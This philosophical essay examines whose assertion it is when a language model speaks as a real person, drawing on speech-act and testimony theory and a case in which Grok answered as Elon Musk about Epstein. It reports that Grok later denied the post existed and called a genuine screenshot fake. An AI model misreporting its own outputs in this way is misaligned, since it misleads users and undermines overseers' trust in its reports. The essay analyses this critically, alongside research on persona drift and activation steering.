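# Whose assertion is it when a language model speaks as a real person?

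## Assertion, testimony and the roles behind a voice

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the first person as real people, living or dead. A user might ask one to answer as the physicist Marie Curie, and the reply might include the sentence "I named polonium after the country of my birth." The sentence is true of Curie. She was born in Warsaw, and she and her husband Pierre named the element after Poland in 1898. But Curie, who died in 1934, did not write the sentence.

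An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true and for which others can hold the speaker to account. If the polonium sentence is one, it needs a speaker, and there are five candidates:

- Curie, the represented person, to whom the word "I" refers.
- The prompter, who instructed the model to speak as Curie.
- The operator, meaning the company or person that runs the model as a service and controls how it appears to users.
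- The model, which produced the words.
- Nobody, in which case the sentence only has the form of an assertion, like a line in a play.

Whose assertion it is matters very little when the subject is polonium, but it matters a good deal when a model writes, as a living doctor, that a drug is safe, or, as a living politician, that a rival took a bribe. Most of the relevant theories are older than language models and are about human speakers.

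### Uttering words and doing something with them

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin founded the general theory of speech acts in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that he started from the idea that a person who speaks acts on several levels at once. Suppose someone calls to a skater, "The ice over there is very thin." Producing an English sentence with that meaning is the locutionary act. Warning the skater by producing it is the illocutionary act, and asserting, asking, ordering and congratulating are acts of the same kind. If the skater takes fright and turns back, the speaker has also performed the perlocutionary act of frightening her.

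The illocutionary act can succeed even if the skater ignores the warning. But Austin thought she must at least hear the words and understand them as a warning, a condition he called uptake. This condition suits warning and telling better than asserting. If Bill says that the station is closed, not noticing that Lisa has left the room, he has failed to tell her anything, but he has still asserted that the station is closed.

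An utterance can also have meaning without being an assertion, as the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out before Austin. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" says the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is. An actor who says on stage "I'm in the biology department" utters a full declarative sentence in the first person, and nobody in the audience takes the actor to believe it. Donald Davidson argued that no special mark could turn a sentence into a real assertion, because liars, jokers and impersonators would use it too. If Davidson is right, the grammar of the polonium sentence cannot show whether anyone asserted it.

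### What turns an utterance into an assertion

Philosophers disagree about what assertion requires besides words. One tradition explains it by the speaker's intentions. Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning" was about what speakers mean, but it can easily be adapted into an account of assertion: the speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. This account requires complex intentions, and whether a machine can have them is disputed. It also excludes an official who repeats a denial with no hope that anyone will believe it, though the official is surely still asserting it.

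Timothy Williamson explains assertion by a rule instead: "One must: assert p only if one knows p." On his account, an assertion is an act to which this rule applies, whether or not the speaker obeys it, so a liar still makes an assertion but breaks the rule. Others accept this approach but want a weaker rule. Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a creationist teacher who cannot bring herself to believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but tells her class that it did because she sees that the evidence favours it. Stella does not know that what she says is true, since she does not believe it, yet she seems to speak properly. Lackey concludes that a speaker needs good grounds for an assertion but does not need knowledge.

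Experiments have supported different rules for assertion. John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she owns one. Most answered no, which suggests a rule that requires truth. When Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel changed the story and asked whether such a statement was permissible, most participants said it was, and Markus Kneer's studies also favour a rule that requires only justification. When a voice has several parties behind it, the exact standard matters less than the fact that any of these rules has to bind somebody.

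Robert Brandom explains assertion by its consequences. Someone who asserts a claim undertakes to defend it against legitimate challenges and licenses hearers to assert whatever follows from it. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, divides this commitment into two obligations. The first is accountability, which means that others may criticise the speaker if the claim is false. The second is discursive responsibility, a duty to either show that the claim is true or take it back when someone properly asks "Is that true?" or "How do you know?"

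Either obligation can exist without the other. At a staff dinner a man remarks of two absent colleagues, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment." If someone asks how he knows, he can say he was only guessing. But if he never invited one of them and begged the other to stay late at the office, his colleagues may fairly blame him for the suggestion, even though he offered it as a guess. A debater who agrees to defend an absurd thesis has to answer every challenge, but nobody may blame her for the thesis being false.

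Marsili adds one more requirement, in reply to an objection from Peter Pagin. A person could announce "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed", and so take on both obligations, without quite claiming that Socrates never existed. To assert something, a speaker must therefore utter words that have it as their content, present it as true, and thereby take on the double commitment. This definition is the most practical one for sorting out the five candidates, because it lets us ask whether a reader may demand each party's grounds and may blame that party if the sentence is false, rather than search for hidden mental states. It leaves open whether a computer program can be blamed. The sanctions Marsili has in mind are mostly losses of reputation and standing.

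Robert Stalnaker describes an assertion as a proposal to add a proposition to the common ground, the stock of propositions that speakers take for granted for the purposes of their conversation. If nobody objects, the conversation goes on as though the proposition were true. This is too broad as a definition, because supposing and conjecturing also add to the common ground, and Stalnaker requires only that people accept the addition for the sake of the conversation. For the same reason, his account describes playing along well. A user who reads the polonium sentence and types "Did Pierre like the name?" has accepted it into the common ground without having to believe that they are talking to Marie Curie.

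### Testimony and the hearer's reasons

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean one party telling another that something is so, in or out of court, as a source of belief. Most of what people know about history or medicine comes from testimony, as does their knowledge of their own date of birth. In *Testimony*, Gelfert (2018) observes that philosophers mostly agree that people learn from what others tell them, but disagree about how and when. Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist, applied the topic to chatbots in Communications of the ACM. Among her first questions were who is testifying when a chatbot answers, and whether the testifier has to be a single human being, or human at all.

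The oldest dispute about testimony is over what reasons a hearer needs to believe a speaker. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only with positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Some of them want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, which is hard to collect because checking one informant usually means relying on another. Others want only evidence about this speaker on this occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, critics of both versions say that such requirements would stop small children from learning anything from their parents. Critics of the second version add the case of a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel and seems reasonable in believing the answer.

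Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that hearers are entitled to believe what people tell them unless something counts against it. Critics usually object that this licenses gullibility, and Lackey illustrates the objection with an example. Passing aliens drop a notebook that seems to report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but Lackey says that believing it would be irrational because the finder knows nothing about how such a text comes about. She holds a hybrid view, on which the hearer needs some modest reasons and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

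The notebook is uncomfortably similar to a chatbot's reply. Reid bases his presumption on the claim that human beings are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Extending it to a program would take a further argument. A reductionist has the more tractable problem of finding out how often the Curie chatbot gets Curie right on questions like the one asked. Stella's pupils seem to learn something about human ancestry from a teacher who does not believe it, so words can be a good source even if the speaker or system that produces them has no belief on the matter.

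Both camps mostly treat what a speaker says as something for the hearer to assess. The assurance view starts from what the speaker gives the hearer. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) describes a man who looks as if he needs to know the time. A woman tells him it is noon, but he doesn't treat this as any reason to believe it. If he doubts her watch, he does her no wrong, but without an excuse of that kind he has slighted her. Had he overheard her telling someone else, he could have ignored her without slighting anyone. Hinchman explains the difference by treating telling as an invitation to trust. The teller intends the hearer to become entitled to believe her simply by recognising that she intends this. In return, she takes on the burden of giving him a reason if someone later challenges his belief and he comes back to her for one. If she has none, she has let him down as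 well as being wrong.

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, likewise holds that being told something gives us a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does, because that reason depends on the speaker freely taking responsibility for the statement's truth. Evidence usually loses value when we learn that someone arranged it, as when a detective finds out that somebody planted a footprint to lead him to the conclusion he drew. Every statement is also arranged to influence what we believe, yet we rely on statements all the time. Moran argues that we can do so because the speaker takes responsibility for the words and gives the hearer a right to complain if they are false.

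Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is unpersuaded by Moran's footprint example. He argues that we distrust the footprint because we imagine someone laying a false trail, and that we would be glad of it if someone had left it to help us. Graham grants that people sometimes give assurances in Moran's sense, but doubts that telling is always or even usually giving an assurance, since small children tell us where their toys are without guaranteeing anything.

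A second objection concerns eavesdroppers. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows as much about your friend as you do, listens in unnoticed. Your friend gave an assurance only to you, but it is hard to see why your belief should be better founded than Evelyn's. Hinchman's version of the view is exposed to this objection, but Graham argues that Moran's is less so because Moran lets the overhearer have the same reason to believe. Evelyn can rely on the fact that your friend will have to answer to you, just as motorists can rely on the threat of a fine to keep most other drivers near the speed limit, even though only the police may impose one.

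In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel describes a practice that any theory of testimony has to explain. If Frost tells me that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and Macy challenges me on it, I don't have to search the stacks. I can pass the buck to Frost by saying that he told me. A speaker who expects to be held responsible in this way has a motive to be careful, which makes what he says more reliable. But Nickel concedes that a guarantee alone doesn't improve anyone's position, because the person giving it may be lying or incompetent. The hearer also needs grounds for trust.

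Suppose nobody vouches for the polonium sentence. On the assurance view, its reader loses the kind of reason for belief that a speaker's assurance provides, and has at best a piece of evidence about Curie. Someone persuaded by the eavesdropper objection will say that the reader may have lost no grounds for belief, provided the system is reliable. But on either view, if someone challenges the belief, the reader has nobody to refer the challenge to.

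### Animator, author and principal

So far "the speaker" has meant one person who chooses the words, says them and stands by them. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, distinguished three roles within this. The animator voices the words, the author chooses the words and the sentiments in them, and the principal is the party whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, so people seldom notice the distinction.

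The animator, author and principal of a statement can be three different people. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, give the example of a press secretary who speaks for a head of state from a text that a speechwriter may have drafted. The secretary is the animator, the speechwriter the author, and the head of state the principal. If the statement turns out to be false, the secretary may be embarrassed and the speechwriter may lose a job, but the head of state is the one who has to defend or withdraw it. Philosophers call an assertion made through someone else in this way a proxy assertion. More than one person can also share the role of author. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech live, the interpreter chooses the words the foreign audience hears and someone else may have written the original, but the politician is still the one committed to what the speech asserts.

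A speaker can also say "I" and mean somebody else by voicing a character. Goodwin and Goodwin discuss a transcript from Marjorie Goodwin's earlier work, in which a boy called Chopper tells a story about Tony, a boy he is quarrelling with. In the story, a group of boys confronts Tony in the street and he runs away. Chopper laughs as he delivers Tony's lines in the first person. The "I" is Tony, but he is what Goffman called a figure, a character in someone else's talk, rather than a principal, so the words don't commit him to anything. If he never said them, he has a grievance against Chopper. Goffman noticed how early people learn to do this, with parents speaking in the first person for their babies, and for dolls, teddy bears "and now toy robots".

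In both cases, an animator says "I" and means someone who is elsewhere. The head of state arranged for the secretary to speak, while Tony arranged nothing, and listeners have to learn this from the setting rather than the words. Goodwin and Goodwin complain that Goffman gave speakers a rich inner life but reduced listeners to points on a grid, and this complaint is serious for impersonation. Chopper's listeners can hear him laughing, but someone who sees a chatbot's reply in a screenshot, without the instruction that produced it, has far fewer clues.

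### How a model comes to write as someone

A language model computes how probable each possible next token, or short piece of text, is given the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation. Training on an enormous body of writing sets the probabilities, and further training shapes the model into a helpful assistant. An instruction such as "Answer as Marie Curie" becomes part of the text that the model has to continue, often after instructions from the operator that the user never sees. It makes words likely that would follow if Curie were speaking, such as the first person and references to the laboratory or Poland. Some researchers therefore describe the model as a simulator, able to continue text in the manner of many different speakers. The basic procedure doesn't check whether Curie ever said or thought any such thing, although some services also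 look up documents and add them to the text.

In Goffman's terms, Curie is the figure in the polonium sentence, and the model, or the machinery it runs on, is the animator. The author is harder to identify because the prompter chose the character, the operator's instructions may have set the tone, the model's computation determined the wording, and Curie's writings may have been in the training data. The sentence may or may not have a principal, and Goffman's scheme provides no way to identify one when nobody has openly taken that role.

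### Three questions to ask of any case

The first question is who, if anyone, made the assertion, meaning who presented the sentence as true and took on a commitment to it.

Whether anyone asserted the words is a separate question from what a listener may conclude from them, since people learn a great deal from things that nobody asserted. If a friend goes to the fridge, obviously for another beer, I have reason to think there is beer in it, though he has told me nothing. A chatbot's reply might be evidence in this way, about Curie or, as Hill suggests of chatbots in general, about what a lot of people say on a topic. How good the evidence is depends on the system's track record.

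The remaining question is who must answer for the words: who must defend or retract them when they are challenged, and who may fairly be blamed if they do harm. Usually that is whoever made the assertion, but the man at the staff dinner had something to answer for even though he asserted nothing about his two colleagues.

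## Grok answers as Elon Musk, and what it means to call a model a simulator

Early on July 6, 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok whether there was evidence that Elon Musk had ever dealt with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI that answers questions in public posts on X. The user referred to Musk in the third person and did not ask for role-play. Grok's answer began with "Yes, limited evidence exists" and then continued as Musk: "I visited Epstein's NYC home once briefly (~30 min) with my ex-wife". The post added that "I" had seen nothing inappropriate there and had declined invitations to Epstein's island.

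The reply went viral, according to Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025). In a follow-up, Grok apologized "for the slip" and said it was an AI made by xAI, "not Elon". Almost a day later the original reply disappeared from X, and Grok began telling users that it had never existed. In one answer it wrote, "The screenshot is fake," and in another it said that it does not respond in the first person as Elon. But Kat Tenbarge, the journalist who writes Spitfire News, had a screen recording of the original.

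Grok had made the opposite mistake a month earlier. A screenshot was circulating that seemed to show Musk taunting Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, and Grok told a user that the post "likely existed and was deleted". Lead Stories (2025) found that Musk had never posted it. Grok's answers about whether someone posted something on X are therefore weak evidence, even when the post is Grok's own.

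### Guesses about the cause

Nobody outside xAI knows why Grok wrote as Musk. The AI researcher Ryan Moulton wondered whether Musk had added "reply from the viewpoint of Elon Musk" to the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. VentureBeat reported this speculation and also quoted a line from xAI's published prompts that instructed Grok to "directly draw from and emulate Elon's public statements and style". An instruction like that could well make Grok slip into the first person.

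The timing makes this hard to confirm. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, a news report from that week, dates a change to the public prompts to 7:01 p.m. Eastern on the Sunday, many hours after the Epstein reply. Lines that first took effect that evening cannot have caused the reply, although the report notes that xAI may have made other changes out of public view.

Two explanations that xAI gave later in the month concern other events. After Grok praised Hitler on July 8, the company blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reported that the update had been active for 16 hours, so it does not seem to have been in place on July 6. xAI also admitted that its next model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when a user asked for the model's own. Willison (2025) noted that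 xAI responded with an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Musk's views could therefore influence a Grok model's answers, but a model can look up what Musk thinks without writing as if it were Musk.

BroBible's *Elon Musk Seemingly Caught Editing Grok AI Answers* suggested that Musk appeared to be answering certain questions himself. If he had typed the reply, it would be his assertion. But the first-person wording isn't evidence that he did, because a language model can produce such a sentence without a person typing it.

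### The simulator account

The idea of a language model as a simulator explains how this happens. Janus, a pseudonymous writer, set it out in 2022, when the best-known language models were base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. Such a model computes the probability of the next token given the previous ones, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which often depends on who is writing. A sentence that begins "In my view the tariff" continues differently in a senator's speech than in a teenager's blog, so a model has to pick up clues about the writer to predict well.

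Janus compared such a model with the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student's lack of knowledge rather than to the laws. Another student, subject to the same laws, may pass. Janus argued that the knowledge and opinions in generated text similarly belong to the character the model is producing, which Janus called a simulacrum. Changing the opening text can make the same network produce a character with the opposite opinions.

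In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied this idea to chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by giving it something like the script of a play. The script describes a helpful assistant, shows a few sample exchanges, and ends with a cue for the user. After the user writes something, the model continues with what that character would plausibly reply, and each message lengthens the script. Because the opening description is short, a long conversation can override it, and the model may end up playing a character the developer never intended.

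Shanahan and colleagues think that a model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied one part for a scripted play, and they use the game of twenty questions to show why. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot, unless it has written its choice down somewhere, only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the same holds for the character a model plays. At any moment many characters are compatible with the text so far, and each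 new token rules some of them out.

The Epstein reply is easy to read this way, without supposing that the model decided to impersonate anyone. "Yes, limited evidence exists" is how someone sums up what is known about another person, not how he talks about a visit he remembers making. After the colon, the next word could have been "Musk" or "he", but the system produced "I". Musk posts constantly on X, often about himself, so text in which he answers a question about himself would not be unusual there. Once the reply contained "I visited", the most likely continuation was more text in the same man's voice, with "my ex-wife" instead of "his ex-wife".

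This reconstruction fits the wording of the post, but so does a hidden instruction to write like Musk, which would have made "I" more likely at that point.

The simulator account also explains what Grok posted afterwards. A helpful assistant would apologise after plainly misspeaking. It might well call a screenshot fake if it showed something a helpful assistant would never write, especially if the assistant could not see the original. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways a person can say something false: believing it, intending to deceive, or making things up without any particular intention. They hold that only the third applies literally to a chatbot. Tenbarge similarly concedes in her article that Grok cannot really lie or tell the truth, though her headline accuses it of lying.

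### How training settles on one character

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models. Commercial chatbots have since had a great deal of further training, called post-training, to make them behave as one particular assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, explain the effect of this training in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, a model first learns to simulate many kinds of characters, including real people, because it needs some model of Barack Obama to predict how one of his speeches will continue. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. But the Assistant keeps traces of the people whose writing the model learned from. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending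 machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three openly available models. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate, and asked it the same 240 questions in each. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network, and averaged them over all the answers in a role to get one vector for that role. They got another vector, m, from answers the model gave as its usual self. The Assistant Axis is m − r, where r is the mean of the role vectors. The researchers could then estimate how close the model was to its default character in any later reply by measuring how far the reply's activations lay along this direction.

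Lu and colleagues could also push a model along the axis by shifting its activations. A model told to act as a lawyer would typically still introduce itself as a language model that could give legal advice. Pushing it away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on the role completely and stop identifying itself as an AI. Pushing models further often made them write in a mystical or theatrical style. The researchers conclude that post-training moves a model towards the Assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there.

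In their simulated conversations, practical requests and coding kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of 23 models from ten organisations, found that some drifted substantially even while coding if the session was long, although a single reminder of the intended character largely corrected this. One explanation, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) attributes to the writer Nostalgebraist, is that the Assistant is a fictional character that developers never fully specify, so the model fills the gaps from its training data.

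Grok was answering a short factual question when it slipped, so the conversation's length and tone don't explain the slip. An experiment on a different model comes closer to an explanation. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent called Paul, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through Discord. One day Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. The instructions that described Paul turned out to reach the model only at the start of a session. On later turns, the model could still read the conversation but no longer had the instructions.

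Fraile Navarro recreated the fault. When the instructions came with every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When they came only at the start and automated status checks followed, 37 of 40 failed. When a lively conversation with a person replaced the checks, the agent stayed in character as Paul in all 20 sessions. Some agents that had lost the character went back to chatting normally, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of them who was talking, only one answered as Paul. With the instructions in place, all 17 did. The samples are small and come from a single model, but they show that a name and a history can remain in the text while a different character says "I".

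When Paul's instructions disappeared, "I" went back to meaning the trained assistant, as one would expect if post-training pulls a model towards that character. In Grok's reply, "I" moved the other way, from the assistant to Musk, whom the question was about. This makes me-too drift an unlikely explanation and lends some weight to the suspicion that a prompt, or a text by Musk that Grok had looked up, pulled it towards him. It could also have been chance, since Grok writes an enormous number of posts and will sometimes produce an improbable word.

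### What the user was talking to

Shanahan and colleagues would say that there was no agent behind either character. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, and a character only appears to have them. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that the model has no authentic voice beneath its characters.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues is some evidence against this view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the model must work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice. If it lands tails, the model must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the base model,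 which had not been post-trained, typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had evidently made the Assistant's preferences affect what the model wrote as the user, which would not happen in a neutral simulator.

Marks and colleagues do not think this proves that the network has goals of its own. They describe possibilities ranging from a network that only pretends to be the Assistant to one that runs characters much as an operating system runs programs, and they are unsure which is right. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between role-playing an agent and being one matters less once a system can send emails and act on the world.

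The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that a user talks to a virtual entity, held together by the memory of the conversation. He says this entity has quasi-beliefs, a term that lets him set aside the dispute over whether language models have real beliefs. A system quasi-believes that it is raining if its behaviour makes sense when we interpret it as believing so, whatever is happening inside it. He argues that these quasi-beliefs don't belong to the trained network, because it serves many conversations at once, or to any particular machine, because a company can move a conversation from one machine to another.

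The entity that wrote Grok's Epstein reply and the ones that later called the screenshot a fake took part in different exchanges. If they did not share a memory, then on this view they may have been different interlocutors with the same name, in which case none of them denied its own earlier statement.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, doubts that a transcript is enough to make the speaker in a conversation the same individual throughout. Different data centres may process successive messages in one chat, with only the transcript passing between them. Birch compares this to seeing a new doctor at every appointment. Even if each new doctor received a full transcript of the earlier appointments, you would not be convinced that you were in effect seeing the same person each time.

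Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two running copies of the same model are much more alike than two doctors. A better comparison would be a second doctor with all the memories and dispositions of the first, who might well count as a continuation of the first. They admit that this reply does not work when a service sends some messages to one model and some to another.

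Keeling and Street instead argue that a chatbot's character is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called a real pattern. An example comes from the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A small shape called a glider appears to crawl diagonally across the grid. Only cells exist at the lowest level, but anyone who tracks gliders can predict the grid with far less work than by calculating every cell. Keeling and Street argue that we likewise predict what a chatbot will write next by considering what its character believes and wants, and that no calculation from the network and the user's brain could practically replace this.

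Keeling and Street also argue that the user helps to create the character. When two people play Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as her rambling bard, each keeps track of what both characters think and acts accordingly. Keeling and Street believe that a user and a model do the same, so the character exists in the exchange between them, and the number of machines involved makes little difference. They take no position on whether the character is conscious.

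But attributing beliefs is also a good way to predict Frodo Baggins, and Keeling and Street do not want to say that he has a mind. They answer that a model keeps producing new behaviour that fits the picture it shares with the user, while a character in a finished novel does not. Even if that is enough reason to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, it is little reason to attribute them to the Musk of the Epstein reply. The user had done nothing to bring him about, and he lasted for only part of one sentence, which left little to predict.

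### From Grok's "I" to Musk

None of these accounts supports inferring "Musk said it" from "a character said it". Shanahan and colleagues treat the character as one of many that the text allowed. For Chalmers, the speaker would be an entity that a conversation's memory sustains, and for Keeling and Street, it would be a pattern that a user and a model maintain together. Musk is not part of the character, the entity or the pattern. He could have made the assertion only if he wrote the words, arranged for Grok to speak for him, or endorsed the words afterwards, and there is no evidence that he did any of these.

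A more accurate simulation would not change this. A close friend may know exactly how you would answer a question, and may say it in your voice, but you haven't told anyone anything until you answer yourself. Musk may well have said something like Grok's sentence before, and Grok may have drawn on it. In that case he is responsible for what he said then, and the evidence for it would be a recording or an article from the time.

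Musk is an unusual represented person because he also controls the operator, but running the company that makes a chatbot does not make the chatbot his spokesman. A press secretary speaks for a head of state because somebody gave the secretary that job. Even the instruction that VentureBeat quotes, to emulate Musk's public statements and style, would have applied only to how Grok wrote, and would not have authorised it to make new statements in his name.

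The three accounts differ over whether anything else in the exchange could have been a speaker. Shanahan and colleagues think nothing could, except in the sense that Hamlet speaks. On Chalmers's view, a Grok that exists only within one conversation might make something like an assertion, but then "I" should refer to Grok, and the sentence is false because Grok has no ex-wife. Keeling and Street allow characters to have beliefs and intentions, so a longer-lived character might satisfy a definition of assertion like the one adapted from Grice. Marsili's definition is stricter because it requires the speaker to take on a duty to defend the claim or take it back. Grok's apology looked like a retraction, but Grok then denied in other threads that there had been anything to retract, and readers cannot hold anyone who does that to a commitment. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine could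 take on such a commitment.

### Who asserted it, and who answers for it

Nobody asserted that Musk had visited Epstein's home. Musk did not write the sentence, as far as anyone knows, and the user had only asked a question. The best candidate for an assertion in the reply is its opening, "limited evidence exists", which answers the question in the assistant's ordinary voice. Whether that counts as an assertion depends on whether a chatbot or the company behind it can assert things this way.

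A reader could take the reply as a reason to look for what Musk himself had said about Epstein, but not as Musk's testimony. It was also a poor guide to the facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described emails in which Musk asked Epstein in November 2012 which day or night would bring "the wildest party on your island". That question doesn't show that Musk visited, but a reader who relied on Grok would have learned only that he had declined invitations.

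xAI has to answer for the post. It ran the model, controlled the instructions that users could not see, and put Grok on X as a source of answers. A court in Hamburg has treated a different Grok post as xAI's own statement. Musk shares that responsibility as head of the company, though not as the "I" of the sentence. xAI also has to answer for the denials, which accused people of faking a screenshot that was real.

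## Asking a model to answer as a named expert

Grok wrote as Elon Musk without being asked, but usually the user asks a chatbot to speak as someone. Suppose a user types, "Answer as Judith Harrow: do rent freezes reduce supply?" Harrow is an invented name that stands in for a real, living economist who has published on housing. The chatbot replies, "Yes. Rent freezes reduce the supply of rental housing, as I have argued for years."

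That reply contains a claim about housing and a claim about Harrow. If the user had left her name out, the chatbot might well have made the same claim about housing in its own voice. So it matters whether a chatbot asserts anything when it speaks as itself, because if it doesn't, there is no assertion for role-play to turn into a pretence.

### Whether a chatbot asserts anything in its own voice

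Chatbots do much of what people do when they assert things. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that if you challenge a chatbot's claim, it will usually defend the claim, explain its reasons, or take the claim back. Chatbots also seem to switch between asserting and other acts, such as asking, warning and telling stories. People who complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" assume that it presented a falsehood as a fact, since they don't complain about falsehoods in a short story they asked it to write. The purpose of chatbots is arguably to inform, because people would stop using them if they were rarely right.

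Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, nevertheless deny that current chatbots can assert. They think that an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means that their job is to represent how things are. The outputs of a base model, trained only to predict text, have no such job. Those of a model that developers have trained further to be correct, or to stick to its sources, may have it. But the people who talk to an asserter must also be able to sanction it, and this involves three conditions:

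- They keep track of its credibility.
- It is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for it.

People keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and training on human ratings may make a chatbot sensitive to those judgments. Butlin and Viebahn, however, see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for the chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to people tracking its credibility, but it doesn't seem to be asserting anything about the temperature, and pressing the button doesn't punish it.

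Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably need to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests of this kind. The later coin-toss experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a trained assistant can favour some tasks strongly enough to affect what it writes, even when it writes as the user. That is some evidence that it cares about something, but not that it has a stake in being believed. If a chatbot misleads someone about rents, the company loses a subscriber, while the chatbot normally starts its next conversation with a different user as though nothing had happened.

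Williams and Bayne consider four objections to chatbot assertion, one of which includes this argument about sanctions, and they answer all four in much the same way. One objection is that a system trained on text cannot understand words such as "red" or "feathery". They reply that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person can partly understand "red" from how it relates to other concepts, and concepts such as addition and infinity seem to depend little on the senses.

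Another objection is that an asserter needs beliefs and intentions. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true. The remaining objections are that an asserter must keep track of other minds, as Grice's account requires, and must be bound by the rules of assertion. Williams and Bayne concede that the models of 2024 reasoned about other minds unreliably and that nobody could sanction them in the full sense.

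But the same is true of toddlers. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" only partly understands the word and may know little about what her parents believe. Her parents still learn something from her, and they can correct her if she actually went to a farm. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, meaning that it has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only partly. They think that chatbots are also proto-asserters, with a different mix of abilities. The self-cleaning thermometer is not, because it cannot explain its readings and uses language only to report a temperature.

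Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that speech acts can come in degrees. Promising and betting, for example, seem to be all-or-nothing. Even if Williams and Bayne are right about the capacity, their account leaves open who is responsible. When a toddler tells the neighbours something false, a parent can correct it. If chatbots are like toddlers in this respect, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they write.

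### Newer evidence about intentions and other minds

Much of this debate relies on experiments from 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans a rhyme before it begins the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of "rabbit", it ended the line with "habit" instead. Later that year, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether the model had intended it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted a representation of bread in the model's earlier activity, it often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it.

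These results make it harder to say that models have nothing like intentions. But a plan to end a line with "rabbit" is much simpler than the intention about a hearer's beliefs that Grice's account requires.

Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models cannot have Grice's kind of intention because they do not understand causes. He borrows an example from Murcia, Spain, where church records from 1600 to 1836 show that a day was 71% more likely to be rainy if the local church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. Long dry spells led people to pray, and dry spells in that region also tended to end in rain, so the prayers and the rain were correlated even though the prayers did not cause the rain. Someone who knew only how often prayer and rain occurred together could not work this out.

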